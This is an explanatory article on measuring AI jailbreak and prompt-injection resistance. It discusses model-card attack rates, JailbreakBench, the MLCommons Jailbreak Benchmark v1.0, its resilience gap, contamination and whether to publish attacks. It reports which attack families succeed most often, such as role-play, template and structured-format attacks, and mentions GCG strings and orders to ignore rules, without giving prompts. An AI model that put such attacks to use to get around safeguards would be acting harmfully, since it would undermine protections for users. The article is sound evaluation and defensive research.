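OpenAI uses *n* for the number of attempts, which is *K* here. It also reports the share of cases in which the model resisted every attack, so readers must subtract that figure from 100% to get the attack success rate.

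The fixed-prompt results omit the number of prompts, but readers can roughly estimate it from the 95% confidence intervals. For example, if the model refused 95% of the time with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, the usual formula would give about 456 prompts. This assumes that OpenAI used that formula and that the prompts were independent.

The card supports a limited comparison between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because both models faced the same fixed prompts. But OpenAI instructed the attackers to break earlier GPT models, and says it therefore expects those models to refuse less often. Astra could score better partly because the prompts target weaknesses specific to its predecessors. The test with adaptive attackers is better evidence of an improvement, since they can respond to each model's answers.

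OpenAI also took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data. If Astra resists those prompts as well as it resists the others, its training has probably generalised beyond the attacks it learned from. Readers could check this if item-level results included the attacker behind each prompt.

To compare these results with another company's, a reader would need at least the requests, the judge and the attack versions. Even comparisons between OpenAI's own cards are risky. In its section on other safety tests, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. If the cards gave version numbers for the grader and dataset, readers could at least tell which scores came from the same set-up.

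The card gives more detail about a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI specifies that this version of Astra had safeguards enabled, unlike the version in the jailbreak tests. The difference between the models is therefore easiest to interpret if Sol had comparable safeguards.

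OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions gives Astra a much lower failure rate, 0.21%, but this is an average per query. If every query had that chance of failure and the results were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 15 queries would be about 3.1%. The remaining gap between 3.1% and 8.5% could come from different attacks, different safeguards or uneven difficulty.

A published configuration could also help outsiders find mistakes. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

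## How shared benchmarks age and what to publish

Withholding the log of a successful attack keeps one working prompt out of circulation. The people who run a shared benchmark must also decide whether to publish the whole test, including its requests, attack code and judge. Publishing everything lets anyone check the results, but it also lets developers train their models on the test and gives attackers working tools. If they publish only the scores, the test stays useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust the people who ran it.

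Contamination means training a model on the test. Suppose the magicians publish TrickBench, and the chatbot's developer trains the chatbot to refuse all 500 of its questions. The chatbot might then reveal 2% of the tricks in TrickBench but 30% of all others. Developers can also contaminate a model by accident, because the training text they gather from the web may include a public test.

A benchmark also becomes less useful when every model does well on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six companies' models on HELM Safety, a collection of tests from Stanford University. On one test, SimpleSafetyTests, all six scored between 0.92 and 1.00 out of 1, so it barely separates them. On HarmBench, another of the tests, they ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. High scores could come from real progress or from contamination, and it's impossible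 to tell which from the scores alone.

### The case for publishing attacks

Chao and colleagues publish JailbreakBench's attack prompts so that others can reproduce its results and use them as baselines. They showed the prompts to leading AI companies before publishing them. They expect publication to do more good than harm, for three reasons. Most attack code is already public, so malicious users can produce such prompts anyway. Most of the information in models' answers to them is available through a search engine. Developers can also use the prompts to train models to be safer.

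The second reason applies only to the answers to JailbreakBench's 100 requests. A template that works on those requests may also work on requests that aren't in any benchmark, so publishing it can give an attacker more than 100 answers. The first reason doesn't account for the computation needed to run the code. GCG needed about 256,000 queries to find each string, while copying a finished string takes none.

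Some evidence supports the third reason and also shows how quickly a public test can age. GCG strings found on Vicuna originally worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5. After Chao and colleagues released the strings, the success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. If so, publication helped protect users. But replaying those strings now reveals little about whether the models resist new ones.

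### The case for withholding them

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* makes two arguments for secrecy. One is that published prompts and templates reduce the effort and expertise an attack requires. This matters most for attacks that work on many models, and for open-weight models, because nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded. The other is that developers can train against public prompts or tune a model to please a public judge, which raises its score without making it safer. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a study of how benchmarks fail, which found that most public benchmarks stay reliable for almost no time. (Some of BenchRisk's researchers also worked on the MLCommons benchmark.)

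MLCommons treats every release of information as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm instead of the most likely one. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

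MLCommons publishes an overall grade and result for each model, but category results only for all models combined. It will publish each model's category results only with margins of error, which version 1.0 can't supply. The judge makes too many errors and gives only a yes or no, without a measure of confidence. Each model also answered just 24 plain requests per category, so one answer changes a rate by about 4 percentage points.

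The main objection to secrecy is that it also hides mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests in another team's "harmful" set by reading them, but outsiders can't read MLCommons' attack prompts. MLCommons did publish the judge's error rates and the benchmark's results, and without both, readers couldn't tell that they are inconsistent. Secrecy also doesn't keep the prompts from insiders. The benchmark's researchers include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and two of the eight tested models came from Google. Nothing suggests that anyone misused their access, but outsiders can't check.

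The secrecy is also incomplete. MLCommons took its attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and its base prompts from a public practice set. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) said in *AILuminate Security*, which describes version 0.5, that version 1.0 would use hidden base prompts, but MLCommons has postponed them to version 1.1. A developer can already train on the public prompts and on published attacks. If this training makes a model safer against attacks in general, the improvement is real, but a tester needs unseen prompts to distinguish it from memorisation.

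### How version 1.0 works

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes the first release to run the whole procedure, from choosing requests to grading models. MLCommons sent about 12,000 practice prompts to 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, as evidence that the request could elicit harm. It ranked the remaining prompts by how many models answered safely, because an attack needs some safe behaviour to break, and kept the top 75 in each of eleven categories. Two people then chose 24 from each category, preferring short, clear requests that were easy to rewrite as attacks, for a total of 264.

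Among requests with at least two unsafe answers, the ranking favours those that exactly two of the 12 models (17%) answered unsafely. The benchmark's rate of unsafe answers to plain requests therefore partly reflects this selection rule, and doesn't show how often models give unsafe answers to harmful requests in general. False alarms from the judge can also get a request through the filter. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of answers at random, a request that all 12 models handled safely would pass about a third of the time.

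MLCommons implemented twelve attacks, at least one from each of the eight categories in its taxonomy. For each attack, it tried various settings on about 15 separate requests and three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. It excluded one attack from the published results because of a problem with the judge, leaving eleven.

As target models, MLCommons took the most downloaded open-weight chat models on the hosting service Together AI, with at most one per company in each size class. It excluded closed models because it couldn't control what their providers did with the prompts, and because the providers' terms might forbid adversarial testing. The three small models were Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five large ones were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

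### The resilience gap

Each model answers every request in plain form and under attack, with the same settings and the same judge. The resilience gap is the resulting drop in the share of safe answers:

$$\mathrm{RG} = s_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{attack}} = u_{\text{attack}} - u_{\text{plain}}$$

Here *s* is the share of answers the judge labels safe, and *u* is the share it labels unsafe. Across all eight models, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that 11.08% of answers to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

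That average hides a large difference between the models. The three small ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five large ones must have averaged about −0.5. In other words, the large models were slightly safer under attack. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had negative gaps, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. With 264 requests, a plain rate near 11% has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. (Using the same requests in both conditions should narrow the margin for the gap.)

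The contrast between small and large models also depends on where MLCommons sets the size cutoff. It defines small models as those with no more than 31 billion parameters but lists Gemma 4 31B as large, possibly because its exact count is slightly above 31 billion. Counting it as small would cut the small models' mean gap from 21 points to less than 16.

Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap a request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and two kinds of rewording scored between 12.0% and 14.9%, only 1 to 4 points above the plain rate. Encoding may score low because some models can't decode the message, in which case a more capable model could be more vulnerable.

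The gap was largest among the harm categories for violent crimes, at 15.11 points, and indiscriminate weapons, at 14.20 points. These two categories also had the lowest plain rates. MLCommons suggests that an attack has the most refusals to bypass where models refuse most often. Sexual content had the highest plain rate and was the only category with a negative gap.

MLCommons can't yet say whether the three models with negative gaps recognised the attacks or misunderstood them, or whether the judge misread their answers. The screening could also have contributed to the gaps. It kept requests that had already led to flagged answers when asked plainly. Some of those answers were probably flagged by mistake, and such mistakes may be less common when the same request is disguised. MLCommons may test separately whether models refuse because of an attack's style or because of the harmful request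 inside it.

A small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. A model that goes from 1% unsafe answers to 9% has the same gap as one that goes from 40% to 48%. A gap of zero can also hide large changes because, as Goel and colleagues point out, an attack can turn unsafe answers into safe ones as well as the reverse. For example, the gap is zero if an attack gets unsafe answers to ten requests that the model would have refused but garbles ten others that it would have answered.

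Contamination can even widen the gap. The practice prompts are published without their attacked versions, so a developer might train a model only on the plain requests. If its rate on those requests fell from 11% to 2% while its rate under attack stayed at 19%, the gap would grow from 8 points to 17, although the model had become safer. Readers therefore need both rates as well as the gap.

### What outsiders can check

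*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* discloses several problems with its own reproducibility, including that MLCommons couldn't reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. It suggests three possible reasons: papers define success differently, older papers tested models that were easier to break, and an attack tuned on one model may not work on others. It doesn't name the attacks or report how far its results were from the published rates, so readers can't tell whether the original finding failed to generalise or MLCommons built a weaker version of the attack.

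One attack used Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and MLCommons noticed only after testing that the same model was on its target list under a slightly different name. Such an attack may work unusually well on the model that helped write it. MLCommons kept the model in the results and calculated the largest effect that removing the attack could have. If Qwen's unsafe rate over eleven equally weighted attacks is *R*, removing one that always succeeded would lower the rate by (1 − *R*)/10. At a rate of 30%, that is 7 points. MLCommons says this wouldn't change Qwen's grade.

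The limit applies only to that attack. MLCommons chose the settings for every attack using three models, including Qwen, so the other ten attacks may also work unusually well on Qwen. Qwen is one of only three small models, so its results strongly affect the finding that small models are more vulnerable. MLCommons plans to check future target lists against a record of every model used to build the attacks or the judge.

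MLCommons planned to test five small and five large models, but two of the ten became unavailable when Together AI changed its service, and only three of the small models remained. If the two missing models were small and had the same mean gap as those three, including them would have raised the overall gap from 7.57 points to about 10.3.

Nobody outside MLCommons can rerun the benchmark from the published material, because MLCommons shares the prompts, answers, labels and code only with authorised reviewers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A review by someone with no connection to MLCommons or the tested companies would be more convincing.

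Ordinary security research has a way to end this kind of secrecy. Goel and colleagues describe how researchers first report a weakness privately and then publish it after a fixed period, typically 30, 60 or 90 days. A benchmark can't follow that schedule while its prompts are still in use, but it could publish them when it retires a version. A reasonable division would be:

| Material | Who gets it and when |
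|---|---|
| Success rules, judge error rates, attack categories, model versions and test dates | Everyone, with the results |
| Outcomes for each request, with codes in place of the text | Everyone, with the results, except where they would point to a severe weakness |
| Attack prompts, code, full answers and judge configuration | Independent reviewers at once, and everyone after the version is retired |
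| Attacks that still work and could cause severe harm | Independent reviewers only |

Readers could recalculate rates and margins of error from the coded outcomes alone, and a checksum published with the results would make later changes to the hidden files detectable.

### From 19.8 points to 7.57

Version 0.5 of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points in October 2025, and version 1.0 reported a gap of 7.57 points in 2026. Almost everything about the test changed between the two versions, so these numbers alone don't show that models have become much harder to jailbreak.

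| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Base prompts | 1,200 in 12 categories | 264 in 11 categories |
| Attacks | 19, judging by their numbering | 11 |
| Judge | One model with instructions | Several models working in stages |
| Unsafe answers to plain requests | 20.1% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe answers under attack | 39.9% | 18.65% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |
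| Models safer under attack | 0 | 3 |

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against reading the drop as progress. The choice of models could explain most of it, since the small models in version 1.0 had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. Goel and colleagues also found that a few tactics had a large effect and others had almost none. Because every tactic counted equally, adding weak ones lowered the average.

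Readers can work out the effect of only one change. Version 1.0 removed the category for specialised advice, and leaving it out of the version 0.5 results barely changes the mean gap. The drop between versions also looks smaller as a ratio, since attacks multiplied the share of unsafe answers by 2.0 in version 0.5 and by 1.7 in version 1.0.

A model's grade can change between benchmark versions even if the model doesn't, because each version grades models against a reference model chosen for that version. Suppose 14% of a model's answers are unsafe, compared with 10% of the reference model's. The ratio is 1.4, which is graded "Good". If the next version uses a reference model with 8% unsafe answers, the ratio rises to 1.75 and the grade falls to "Fair".

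### Linking versions with an anchor subset

To measure progress between versions, testers need to keep part of the old test and run it again. This anchor subset is a fixed group of requests, attacks and settings, together with the old judge. Running it on the new models shows how much of the reported change comes from the models and how much comes from the test:

$$G_{\text{new}}^{1.0}-G_{\text{old}}^{0.5} = \left(G_{\text{new}}^{0.5}-G_{\text{old}}^{0.5}\right)+\left(G_{\text{new}}^{1.0}-G_{\text{new}}^{0.5}\right)$$

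*G* is the resilience gap, with a subscript for the group of models and a superscript for the version of the test. The first bracket is the difference between the two groups of models on the old test. The second is the effect of changing the test while the models stay the same. MLCommons has published both terms on the left, but not the remaining term, the new models' gap on the old test.

Suppose the eight new models had a gap of 12 points on the old test. Then 7.8 points of the 12.2-point drop would come from the models and 4.4 from the new test. If their gap were 19.8 points, the entire drop would come from the new test.

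Even the part that comes from the models may not be progress. MLCommons drew the 39 older models from a public ranking and the eight newer ones from a list of downloads, so the two groups may differ in size and popularity as well as age. Comparing successive models from the same developers would give better evidence.

Rerunning all of version 0.5 would take about 22,800 attacked answers per model, assuming 19 attacks on 1,200 requests. An anchor subset with 200 requests and five attacks would take 1,000. The subset would need both strong and weak attacks and requests from every category, or it might not represent the old test well. The testers would also use saved results to calculate the old models' gap on the same subset.

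Testers can also use saved answers to isolate the effect of a new judge. If they run the new judge on the old answers, any change in the rates comes from the judge alone. This works even if the old models are no longer available.

An anchor subset can become contaminated too, so testers need to keep it secret and compare it with fresh requests. An old open-weight model can help check whether the two sets are equally hard, because its training ended before anyone wrote the fresh requests. If it gives unsafe answers to 40% of each set, that suggests they are equally hard. If a new model then gives unsafe answers to 10% of the anchor requests and 30% of the fresh ones, it has probably trained on the anchor requests or very similar ones.

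MLCommons recognises the need for stable comparisons. Goel and colleagues list changes between releases among the things to monitor, and MLCommons called for documented attack settings when it announced version 0.7. But version 1.0 doesn't report a rerun of any fixed part of version 0.5. Outsiders can't do this rerun themselves, because MLCommons didn't name the older models or release the attacks.

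### Models that change behind one name

An anchor subset keeps the test fixed, but a hosted model can change under the same name if the provider retrains it or puts a filter in front of it. Even a dated model name may not guarantee the same behaviour. Chao and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-3.5, and the success rate of their GCG strings still appears to have fallen from 47% to about 5%.

Hosted models can change over time, which affects comparisons between attacks. Suppose one attack scored 60% on a hosted model in March and another scored 45% in September. The first attack might score only 30% in September, so the second could be the stronger one. Testers should rerun the older attack at the same time as the new one and report the dates. They can also send a few fixed prompts before and after a long test to see whether the model changed.

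Open-weight models avoid most of this, since anyone can keep a copy. But Chao and colleagues found that running some models through Together AI instead of on their own machines changed success rates by 1 to 3 points. Their leaderboard therefore records both the date and how each model was run. A difference that small wouldn't affect most conclusions, but it could reverse a close ranking.

### Attackers who adapt

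A fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, even if the models and the test never change. An attacker who adapts can still use every attack in the set, so their best result is at least as good.

The 18.65% in version 1.0 is lower still because it averages strong attacks with weak ones, and an attacker would have no reason to use both equally. Role-play and template attacks alone reached 35.7%, and an attacker who could pick the best attack for each request would do at least as well as with any single attack. Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier model tested could still be jailbroken, although some took hours and others minutes.

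Testers can instead measure how much effort a successful attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under this measure, a model doesn't count as safe just because it resists a fixed list of attacks. But cost estimates are harder to reproduce than success rates on fixed prompts because they depend on the testers' skill, and a more experienced team might find a cheaper attack.
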